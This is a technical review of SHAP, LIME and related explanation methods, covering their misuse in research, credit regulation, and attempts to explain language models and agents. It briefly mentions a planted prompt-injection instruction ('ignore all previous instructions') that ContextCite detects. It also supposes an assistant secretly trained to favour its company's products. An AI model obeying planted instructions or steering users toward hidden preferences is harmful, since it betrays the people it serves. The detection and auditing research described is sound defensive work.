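Engineers use these scores to debug a model, but many researchers use them to learn about customers, patients or markets. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in business research. They found more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. Many only mentioned the methods, so they went through the papers until they had 150 that used one to explain a model. Of these, 91% used SHAP and 14% used LIME, including 5% that used both.

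In 42% of the 150 papers, the researchers clearly treated the scores as facts about the data. The wording in another 15% could be read that way. Some researchers inferred from a positive score that a feature raises the outcome. Others ranked the real causes of an outcome by their scores, or advised managers to act on the top few. In one paper, the researchers claimed to show what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. About three-quarters of the papers that clearly contained this mistake came from leading journals, roughly the same as the share of such journals in the sample.

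The inference can fail in two places. The model may not have learned how the world works, and the explanation may not describe the model. Even if the explanation is perfect, two correlated causes are enough to produce the first failure. Suppose that a borrower's risk of default is 10%, plus 10 percentage points for a low income and 10 for heavy debts. The two usually occur together, and a lender's model uses only income:

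| Borrowers | Number per 100 | True risk | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and heavy debts | 45 | 30% | 29% |
| Low income only | 5 | 20% | 29% |
| Heavy debts only | 5 | 20% | 11% |
| Neither | 45 | 10% | 11% |

The model is within one point of the truth for 90 borrowers in 100, so its accuracy gives little sign that anything is wrong. Its average prediction is 20%. For a borrower with both problems, interventional SHAP gives income +9 points and debts 0, which correctly describes the model. But someone who concluded that debts don't matter would be wrong, because clearing this borrower's debts would cut the true risk from 30% to 20%. They would also overestimate the benefit of a higher income, which would lower the prediction by 18 points but the risk by only 10. Another analyst's model might use only debts and fit just as well, and that model's SHAP scores would then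 support the opposite conclusion.

Conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem, because its scores can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. It gives income 5.4 points and debts 3.6, since heavy debts usually indicate a low income. That looks closer to the truth. But if debts had no effect and a low income added 20 points by itself, a model that used only income would be exactly right, and conditional SHAP would still give income 6 points and debts 4.

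Ragodos and colleagues tested the inference on simulated loan applications, which they approved or rejected using a weighted sum of ten features. A neural network learned to predict these decisions with 86% accuracy. They used SHAP to explain the approval of a fictional applicant called John, who was 61 and married, with no late payments. SHAP gave the largest score to his payment record, although credit score had the largest weight in the true rule. It gave marriage a negative score, although marriage slightly helped applicants.

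The payment record's high score may not be an error, because a SHAP score reflects how an applicant compares with the average. The average applicant in the simulation had 12 late payments in two years, and John had far fewer. The sign for marriage is harder to justify, since John was on the favourable side of the average there too. The network may have learned the effect of marriage wrongly, because the true effect was tiny and married applicants more often had a cosigner.

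The same problems appeared in tests on 100 of the simulated applicants. Neither method was good at recovering the signs, order or top features of the true effects, and SHAP did significantly worse than LIME. Averaging explanations over several accurate models helped, as did dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its mean, but combining SHAP with LIME didn't. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the scores to suggest hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by other means.

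### Explanations of scientific models

Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show how a phenomenon works. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match what happens in the world, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model, but neither measures whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

They build the argument on the X-ray case. Tests at new hospitals revealed the model's reliance on side markers because the markers were linked to the diagnosis only in the original data. But suppose that sick patients everywhere are also positioned differently for their X-rays. A model that relies on position and one that relies on signs of disease would then make the same predictions at every hospital, and no test on collected X-rays could tell them apart. Distinguishing them would require an X-ray of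 a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Someone would have to obtain it deliberately, by altering an image or finding a ward that positions all its patients the same way, and would already have to know what to vary.

A model could match the phenomenon on every possible input and still use a different mechanism, since many mechanisms can produce the same outputs. One reply is to allow only models built around the right causal structure. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model would describe that structure, but point out that the researcher put it there rather than learning it from the explanation.

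Their argument also applies to methods that trace the computations inside a network, because those too describe only the model. It still allows researchers to take ideas from explanations, provided that existing theory or a new experiment supports those ideas. In the earlier gene simulation by Chen and colleagues, for instance, high SHAP scores gave a useful shortlist of genes to study, which researchers could have tested in the laboratory before believing it.

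*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a more favourable view. It argues that all scientific models simplify, and that an imperfect explanation can still give insight if its users stay aware of where it is inaccurate. That standard is reasonable but hard to meet with a list of SHAP values. A physicist who ignores friction knows what she has left out and roughly when it matters, but someone reading the list can't tell from it which interactions are missing.

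### What the law asks for

American credit law required lenders to give reasons for refusals long before LIME existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The official commentary on the rules allows several methods of choosing the reasons for a decision based on a credit score. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If the score is a sum of separate points for each factor, those shortfalls are exactly the negative interventional SHAP values. Another is to compare the applicant with those who only just passed, which amounts to using a different baseline.

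So for simple scorecards, the law allows lenders to use the same arithmetic as SHAP. It also requires them to explain why an applicant did worse than others, which SHAP can do. As with the two lenders' points for savings, the explanation needn't show the applicant what to change.

In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for adverse decisions. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of that approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

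In the European Union, data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't name an explanation method. This right matters for lending because systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

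The starting date of the right in Article 86 is unclear. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules on this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the right may formally have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A refused applicant would therefore have a much stronger legal case from December 2027.

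Britain has no equivalent rules for AI in finance. Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) describes a consistent policy of relying on existing frameworks. The FCA has also run an experiment on explaining credit decisions, *Credit where credit is due* (2025).

Supervisors elsewhere also rely mostly on general rules about models. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found that only a few national authorities had issued specific guidance on managing the risks of models. Much of this guidance requires boards to understand their models and independent staff to check that the models are sound, but does not mention explanation methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that the existing methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They suggest that supervisors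 might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and has adequate safeguards, or limit its use in calculating the capital a bank must hold. These are their own views, not the institution's policy. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, says there is also no known correct explanation to judge SHAP and LIME against.

The most direct official statement is guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Under this guidance, an insurer's use of a complex system could be conditional on tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", with recognition of their limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, the insurer could consider a simpler model. The guidance doesn't specify how an insurer would find out that a particular explanation has fallen short. The insurer also chooses the baseline and settings,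 which leaves room for selective reporting.

### Popularity as evidence

Companies had reasons to adopt these methods that had little to do with accuracy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces their spread to 2016, when the American defence research agency DARPA began a programme on explaining black boxes and the EU adopted its data protection law, which made explanation a matter of compliance. Some of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed felt similar pressure from managers, who promoted explanations that sometimes became a formality. These methods suit such demands because they run on almost any model and always return an answer.

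The popularity of these methods is weaker evidence that they work because users don't regularly discover wrong explanations. A bank whose model predicts defaults badly loses money and can compare the predictions with what borrowers did. It has no similar check on its explanations. A wrong explanation can still give the applicant a plausible reason and contain scores that add up, and nobody observes the correct explanation. Debugging is the main exception, because an engineer who acts on a wrong explanation finds that the fix doesn't work.

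A method's popularity is weak evidence that it works well. Business researchers chose SHAP more than six times as often as LIME, although LIME recovered the true effects better in the simulation by Ragodos and colleagues. That comparison isn't entirely fair to SHAP, which doesn't aim to measure those effects, and the simulation used LIME without its default binning. But many of the business researchers wanted to measure those effects. The popularity of criticism is also weak evidence against the methods. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of almost 50, conclude that the field needs a fundamental change of direction, yet they exclude debugging from their critique and call it a useful application.

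## Attempts to explain large language models

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues said that LIME would be able to explain classifiers that had not yet been proposed. Large language models are a hard test of that claim, partly because people seldom use them as classifiers. LIME and SHAP assume a model that returns one number for each input, and Sarpong and Commey define a model the same way in their survey. A language model returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and no step produces a single number to divide into Shapley values.

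Prompts also lack the fixed columns of a loan application, so an analyst must choose whether to split them into tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. To test the effect of an applicant's income, the analyst can replace it with another applicant's. A word has no such obvious replacement, and deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". The analyst must also run a very large model on each altered copy. LIME explained a random forest with 5,000 copies in under three seconds. If a language model takes two seconds to answer, 5,000 answers take almost three hours.

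### Turning an answer into a number

The usual solution is to keep the model's original answer and measure how likely that answer remains after removing part of the prompt. If the answer $R$ consists of the tokens $r_1,\dots,r_T$, and $x_S$ is the prompt with only the features in $S$ left, its probability is

$$p(R\mid x_S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(r_t\mid x_S,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

A single pass over the altered prompt and the old answer gives the probability of each token in that answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything new. LIME or SHAP can then treat the product of these probabilities, or its logarithm, as the model's output.

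Suppose a traveller gives a model a hotel's rules and asks whether the hotel accepts dogs. The model answers "No" with a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.30 when the sentence about pets is removed. Scoring the sentence by this drop shows that the model relied on it, but not whether the model would otherwise have said "Yes" or "The rules don't mention pets", which matters to the traveller. The score also depends on the answer's exact wording. Removing a sentence may lead the model to express the same fact in different words, and the probability of the original wording then falls even though the meaning is the same.

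This way of scoring also needs token probabilities, so nobody can apply it directly to a service that returns only text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) counts any method that uses these probabilities as white-box. That definition is stricter than the usual one, since the original LIME also used a classifier's probabilities, but it reflects a real difference in access.

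*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) generates a new answer to each shortened prompt and measures how many words it shares with the original answer, giving more weight to rare words. The method works with any chat service because it doesn't need the model's probabilities, but shared words are a crude measure of meaning. "It is safe to take these drugs together" and "It is not safe to take these drugs together" differ by one word, so a part of the prompt that reverses the advice could get a low score. If the model samples its words at random, two answers to the same prompt can also differ by chance.

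TokenSHAP scores each token by averaging the similarity over the tested prompts that contain it and subtracting the average over those that don't. Despite its name, it doesn't use the Shapley formula. With every combination included, its score is essentially the Banzhaf value.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and comparing their importance scores with those of the real words. The real words scored 0.033 higher on average. The gap was 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words' importance directly, and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so chance could account for much of TokenSHAP's gap. The limitations Horovicz and Goldshmidt list are the amount of computing the method needs, the variation between runs, and the assumption that tokens' contributions add up.

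### Tracing an answer to supplied documents

The most convincing results come from the narrower question of which sentences in a supplied document led the model to make a particular statement. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from finding sentences that support the statement, which is what a citation usually does. If the model misread a sentence about a drug's dose, the document may contain nothing that supports its answer, but their method could still identify that sentence.

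ContextCite is close to LIME without the distance weights. It removes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original statement each time and converts it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear model with the lasso and uses the coefficients as scores. In one example, 32 altered copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but the lasso can approximate them well when only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true.

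The method was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With only 32 copies, it matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, or the removal of one sentence at a time. Attention weights, which measure how strongly a network links its tokens, came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

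These comparisons measured how much the statement's probability fell when the top sentences were removed, so they rely on the same assumptions as the method. This is less of a problem here than it was for pictures with black patches, because an article usually remains readable without a few sentences.

Three further tests are more persuasive because their outcomes don't depend on that measure:

- Llama-3-8B judged the accuracy of its own answers better when it saw only the top-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole text.
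- It also answered questions better when it tried again with only those sentences.
- When an attacker had hidden an instruction in the text, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

The last result is useful for security because a person can recognise such an instruction at once but is unlikely to read a whole article looking for it. However, this kind of tracing can only find an attack that influenced the answer, so finding nothing for one question doesn't mean the document is harmless.

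ContextCite can miss influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer, because it holds them fixed when it traces a later statement. If an answer gives a wrong dose in its first sentence and repeats it in its third, the third sentence remains likely even without the document, since the model can copy the dose from the first. ContextCite may then attribute almost none of the repetition to the document sentence that caused the mistake.

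*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduced MExGen, which explains long texts by scoring large units first and then smaller ones. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used it to explain short answers by Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It first scored each sentence in the passage, then split only the top sentence into words. For a passage with 20 sentences of 20 words each, this avoids scoring 400 words separately. But it can miss an important word in the second-ranked sentence, and a poor choice of sentence makes the word scores less useful.

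*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces a single name or number to the supplied text. It uses a simple predictor that looks for similar passages in that text and predicts whatever token came next there. Exact Shapley values are fairly quick to compute for this predictor, and the method was 11–23% more accurate than earlier ones at tracing tokens. However, it uses a network's hidden states to measure similarity, so it isn't model-agnostic, and its Shapley values describe the simple predictor rather than the language model.

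### Fluent rewrites and stand-in models

Two methods from 2026 address the unnatural prompts and the cost of queries. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps that LIME leaves. For each explanation, Claude wrote 20 fluent versions of a text, half meant to keep the predicted class and half meant to change it. Mihaila and colleagues used the method to explain BERT classifiers, not Claude itself, and say they haven't tested it on generative models.

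They compared the scores with words that people had marked as important in 150 texts. They measured the chance that a marked word scored higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get about 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients (white-box) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

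Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low grammar score to broken sentences providing no signal. But a method with no signal would score about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would raise its grammar score to 0.745 and its hate-speech score to 0.664, higher than any other method in the table. LIME's scores therefore contained information about the marked words, but may have been read in the wrong direction.

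The comparison also measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the classifier. LIME-LLM targets words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and its developers tuned the helper's instructions on examples with marked words. Some of the agreement could therefore come from what the helper has learned about which words people consider important. Replacing a word with a fluent alternative can also affect a prediction differently from deleting it, so the two approaches measure different effects.

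*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) reduced the number of calls to the model being explained by using a second model. Picov and Goru got one answer from GPT-4o-mini, then gave many altered prompts to Qwen-8B, a smaller open model, and measured the probability it assigned to that answer. They compared this method with gSMILE, a version of LIME that generates new text with the original model for each altered prompt. The thesis *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) used gSMILE to produce word scores for GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

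On 50 short questions with hand-labelled influential words, the stand-in agreed with the labels better than gSMILE did. On questions with supplied documents, its F1 score for finding the relevant sentences (where 1 is perfect) was 0.93 when there were two or three sentences to choose from, but 0.46 when there were nine to eleven. Removing one sentence at a time did worse in both cases.

These results don't show that the method explains GPT-4o-mini. Once the answer exists, every score comes from Qwen-8B, so the explanation would be identical if a different model, or a person, had written the same answer. The labels can't reveal a difference either, since they record which words or sentences ought to matter. If GPT-4o-mini had reached its answer in an unusual way that Qwen-8B doesn't share, this method would miss it, even though an explanation would be most useful in that case.

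LIME and SHAP are more practical when the language model returns a single decision. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters that return probabilities for a fixed list of options without writing text. The company TypeSafe AI introduced this type of model in September 2026, and others soon followed. Each query takes only one pass, so running 512 altered inputs took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds.

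Delaunay planted rules in the prompts to see whether the scores would recover them. Working with probabilities can obscure a rule that either of two phrases can trigger. If one phrase gives a probability of 0.99 and both together give 0.9999, the second phrase seems to add almost nothing. On the log-odds scale, the same change is from 4.6 to 9.2. SHAP recovered 89–100% of the planted either-or interactions with log-odds, compared with 57–82% with probabilities. The scale can therefore determine whether an explanation reveals the rule, even when the output is a single number.

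### Why separate word scores mislead

Separate scores for two parts of a text can't show whether the model's output depends on both together or whether either one would be enough, as with the loan applicant's clean record and guarantor. This problem is common in language because words change each other's meaning.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, as if each were praise. The invented scores below show how this happens in a simple model. All words other than "never" and "fails" stay in place, and a positive output means the review sounds favourable.

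| Words kept | Model's output | SHAP's line | Best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "never" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "fails" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If "never" is added first, it lowers the output by 1. If it is added after "fails", it raises the output by 3, from −1 to 2. Its Shapley value is the average of −1 and 3, which is 1. "Fails" also gets 1. The scores correctly add up to 2, but subtracting the score for "never" to predict the effect of deleting it gives an output of 1. The model returns −1, because the remaining sentence is "Her acting fails to impress."

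The table also shows how the $R^2$ of a SHAP explanation can fall below zero. The outputs average 0, and their squares add up to 6. SHAP's line is off by 2 in two rows, so its squared errors add up to 8 and its $R^2$ is $1-8/6$, or −1/3. Guessing 0 every time would give a higher $R^2$, 0. Even the best-fitting line has an $R^2$ of only 1/3. An explanation that gives each word −1 and the pair +4 fits every row exactly.

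Kang and colleagues measured $R^2$ on real texts by comparing each explanation's predictions with the model's outputs on 10,000 randomly masked copies. These are some of their results:

| Task and number of features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
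| Questions about a paragraph, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP did worst on film reviews, where the model was DistilBERT, a small classifier that doesn't generate text. The other rows are for Llama-3.2-3B, which does generate text. SHAP's results there were mixed, and some were slightly positive. LIME's $R^2$ stayed positive throughout, so scoring words separately doesn't necessarily produce negative values.

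$R^2$ can be negative even when the software has calculated the SHAP values correctly. SHAP's linear approximation has to match the model on the complete text and the empty one, but this test uses copies with about half the words missing. Nearly all random copies of a 1,000-word review keep between 450 and 550 words. If the approximation is too high or too low in that range, it is wrong about almost every copy. The copies' outputs may differ little from each other, so these errors can be larger than the variation in the outputs, which makes $R^2$ negative. Such a result still means that SHAP predicts the model's output poorly when much of a text is missing.

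The test favours SPEX in one respect, because both use randomly masked copies of the text. A review with half its words missing is unlike the text the model was trained on, so an explanation that accurately describes how the model processes such fragments may not describe how it processed the full review.

### Finding interactions with fewer queries

With 100 features, there are about 79 million sets of up to five features, so a method can't test each set separately. SPEX relies on two regularities that Kang and colleagues observed in their models. Only a few sets have much effect, and most of those contain fewer than five features. The method writes the model's output as a sum of one term for each set of features:

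$$f(m)=\sum_k(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k).$$

Here $m$ is the list of remaining features, $k$ is a set of features, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ is the number of features in $k$ that remain. A term changes sign whenever one of its features is removed or restored. In the table for "never fails", the terms are −1/2 for each word and 1 for the pair.

SPEX chooses its masked copies so that the terms fall into groups and a batch of outputs reveals each group's total. If a group contains only one large term, the total is close to that term, but the term's features are still unknown. To identify them, SPEX repeats the batch with certain features switched on or off. The total changes sign if the term includes an odd number of the switched features, so each repetition helps narrow down which features the term includes. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages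 from noisy signals, so SPEX can tolerate a few wrong signs. Once it identifies a term, it subtracts that term from other groups, which may leave some of them with only one large term too.

This takes far fewer queries than testing every set, but the number is still large. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, say it takes about 20,000 queries for 100 features. Kang and colleagues used 31,488 in their main setting, for inputs with 93 to 215 features. At one second per query, 20,000 queries take more than five and a half hours if run one after another. Users can run them in parallel because SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, but they still have to pay for every query.

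ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries, or roughly 2,000 for 100 features. It relies on a third regularity, that important large sets of features usually contain important smaller ones. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples by removing one feature at a time from the most important sets. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the most important.

ProxySPEX masks random features, queries the language model and fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the results. Trees suit this pattern because they split first on features that matter alone and then on features that matter in combination. Another algorithm converts the trees into the same kind of sum that SPEX uses, and ProxySPEX keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests.

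The trees could have trouble capturing an interaction between words that have no separate effect. Suppose the output for "never fails" were 1 with both words or neither, and −1 with only one. Neither word would change the output on average, so a first split on either would not improve a tree's fit.

Butler and colleagues demonstrated the tenfold saving in queries on two models that don't generate text, a BERT model that classified reviews and CLIP, which matches images with captions. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for the review classifier and fivefold for CLIP. They also explained answers by two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where ProxySPEX fitted the outputs better than a lasso model that scored each feature separately. SPEX had too few queries in the Llama tests to compete, so those tests don't measure how many queries ProxySPEX saves.

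For many purposes, modeling interactions won't be worth the extra computation. ContextCite used a linear model to find a planted instruction, and 32 queries can be enough for a long text. An interaction method is more useful when the answer depends on a combination of facts. In one example with 128 sentences, the three sentences SPEX identified as the most important set were exactly those people had marked as necessary for the answer.

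Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, so that the trolley was moving away from the people on the track. When asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave both occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a harmful combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggested that the model was recalling the original puzzle.

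Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered a puzzle about whether to pull a lever only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which is about not having stretched. This was surprising because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The deletion independently confirmed that the sentence lowered accuracy, but the model was still wrong nearly 80% of the time, so most of the failure had other causes.

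The generative models in these studies were mostly small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues tested a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, but used it as a classifier by asking for a one-word answer and scoring "true" against "false". It is not yet known how well the methods describe much larger models that write long answers.

### Reasoning, goals and agents

Even perfectly accurate scores for every sentence in a prompt would apply only to that prompt and one answer. They might show that a model followed a hidden instruction, but researchers would have to test other instructions to learn whether it would follow one worded differently.

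Removing parts of a prompt can't isolate what a model learned in training, because that learning stays the same for every altered copy. Suppose a company has trained an assistant to favour its own products. An explanation might give most of the credit for a recommendation to the words "Which phone should I buy?", which did prompt it, but the preference can't receive a score because it isn't part of the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues infer that a model probably relied on its training when no supplied sentence has much effect on a statement. This inference doesn't show what the model learned or whether it is pursuing a goal.

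Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so an analyst who removes parts of the prompt must either keep the original reasoning or have the model generate it again. If the reasoning is kept, the answer may hardly change because the reasoning already contains it, and the explanation then understates the prompt's influence. Generating new reasoning for every altered prompt makes each query take much longer, and random differences between the chains add noise.

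Some researchers therefore treat the steps of reasoning as the features. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares many methods for studying chains of reasoning, including CC-SHAP, which applies Shapley values to tokens, and several that alter a step and check whether the answer changes. Its own method, AttriCoT, uses only the generated text. These methods can show that a step affected the answer, but that does not establish that the written reasoning represents the model's hidden computations.

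Asking the model to explain itself doesn't settle that question. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used LIME to compare the words that influenced a model's answer with those that influenced its explanation. They tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. For the larger model on one data set, the average rank correlation was only 0.18 with LIME, compared with 0.42 with a version of integrated gradients.

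The low LIME figure might mean that the model's explanations were unfaithful, but LIME's sampling noise would also lower it. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to produce explanations with higher correlations. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not from one attribution method to the other. If training had simply made the explanations more faithful, both methods' scores should have improved somewhat, so a higher LIME score isn't enough to show that a model's explanations have become more faithful. The measurement also takes a lot of computation. With 500 altered prompts for the answer and 500 for each of five explanations, LIME needs 3,000 runs per question.

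Agents, language models that take actions with software tools, are harder to explain. An agent may read an email, search a database and save a note before it cancels a booking an hour later. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) points to memory and tools as the main ways agents go beyond answering from a single context. Removing the email from the record and rescoring the cancellation leaves in place the searches and notes that the email caused. Rerunning the whole task without the email would include those effects, but it takes much longer, and the database may have changed since.

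*LMLineage* (2026) argues that existing attribution techniques are inadequate for agents, whose decisions depend on many turns, tool calls and changes to the context. It proposes that a suitable tool should follow this process over time without changing the agent, delaying it with extra model runs, or needing a GPU. Methods like LIME and SHAP do poorly by these standards because they run the model repeatedly. An auditor investigating a single incident afterwards could still accept the extra runs.

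Even in a complete record of an agent's work, the most important step depends on the question being asked. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) criticises methods that rank earlier steps and pick a single main cause. A customer's message may explain why the agent used the cancellation tool, while a database result explains which booking number it entered. The paper's method therefore has the auditor state a question in plain language before it assigns credit, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended for simpler models.

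## Comparisons with methods that use the model's internals

Kernel SHAP runs a decision tree thousands of times to estimate scores that an analyst could calculate exactly from the tree's branches. White-box methods use internal details such as these branches, so each method works only on certain types of model. Some are only faster than model-agnostic methods, some give more stable results, and some show intermediate steps in the model's computation, which a list of input scores cannot include.

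### Exact Shapley values for trees

The studies of data scientists and fraud analysts used TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP that *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds an output. To find the output when only some features are known, TreeSHAP follows the matching branch wherever the tree tests a known feature. Where the tree tests an unknown feature, TreeSHAP takes both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way.

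If no path asks about the same feature twice, a leaf $\ell$ with output $o_\ell$ contributes

$$v_\ell(S)=o_\ell\prod_{i\in\ell}p_i(S),$$

where the product covers the features on the path to that leaf. For an unknown feature, $p_i$ is the share of training examples that took this branch. For a known one, it is 1 if the applicant takes the branch and 0 otherwise. Shapley values are additive, so TreeSHAP can score each leaf separately and add up the results.

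Suppose the bank from the first loan example writes its rule as a tree that asks about income, then past defaults, then a guarantor, and half the training examples go each way at every question. Two leaves approve the loan. For the applicant who has all three features, the scores are:

| Leaf | Income | Clean record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| High income, past default, guarantor | 1/12 | −7/24 | 1/12 |
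| Total | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The totals add up to 5/8, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 3/8. They differ from the earlier 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 because removing a feature now means averaging over its possible values instead of setting it to false.

The path to the first leaf doesn't include the guarantor feature, so only four combinations of features matter there. Ignoring features that aren't on the path saves far more work in a large model. Lundberg and colleagues trained 2,300 trees on 333 features to predict the progress of kidney disease. No path to a leaf had more than five splits, so TreeSHAP needs to consider at most five features per leaf, whereas going through every combination of all 333 would take about $10^{100}$ steps.

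TreeSHAP also avoids listing the combinations of those five features. A subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on how many features it contains, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each subset size as it moves down the tree. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and a depth of $D$, the number of steps grows in proportion to $TLD^2$. For the kidney model, that is at most about 1.8 million basic steps per prediction.

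Lundberg and colleagues compared TreeSHAP with Kernel SHAP and with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method on simulated data, using models of 1,000 trees. TreeSHAP was thousands of times faster and gave the same scores on every run. The other two methods needed more samples as the number of features grew to keep their noise constant. On the kidney data, reducing the noise to 1% of the tenth-largest score by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time. These figures understate the time sampling takes, because they include only the time spent running the model and assume a single background example.

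The speed also makes it practical to score pairs of features. In the loan tree, the clean record and the guarantor have an interaction score of −3/16, which is negative because each makes the other less useful. The kidney data has 55,278 pairs, and scoring them by sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time. In this case the internals only reduce the computing time. The formula for pairs doesn't require a tree, so a model-agnostic method could in principle provide the same scores.

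*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for models other than trees that also have a useful structure, including linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, and says that exact calculation is generally feasible only with such structure. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) sped up TreeSHAP by up to 10.6 times for single features and 58 times for pairs on an ordinary processor, and the developers of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, have merged the new code.

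### One rule, two trees, different scores

TreeSHAP removes Kernel SHAP's sampling noise, but the user still has to choose how to handle removed features. One option, called interventional, compares the case being explained with a set of background cases. It gives the same scores that Kernel SHAP would reach with unlimited samples and the same background set, so the proofs about SHAP apply to it in full.

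The other option, called path-dependent, uses the shares of training examples at each branch, as in the loan tree. Wettenstein and colleagues describe it as the more widely used. Lundberg and colleagues intended these shares to give the conditional average, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows with a counterexample that they don't.

The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have both a high income and a home. Of every 100 people in its data, 45 have both, 5 have only the income, 5 have only the home, and 45 have neither. The bank can write this rule as a tree that asks about income first or as one that asks about the home first. Both trees make the same decision about everyone, but an approved applicant gets these scores:

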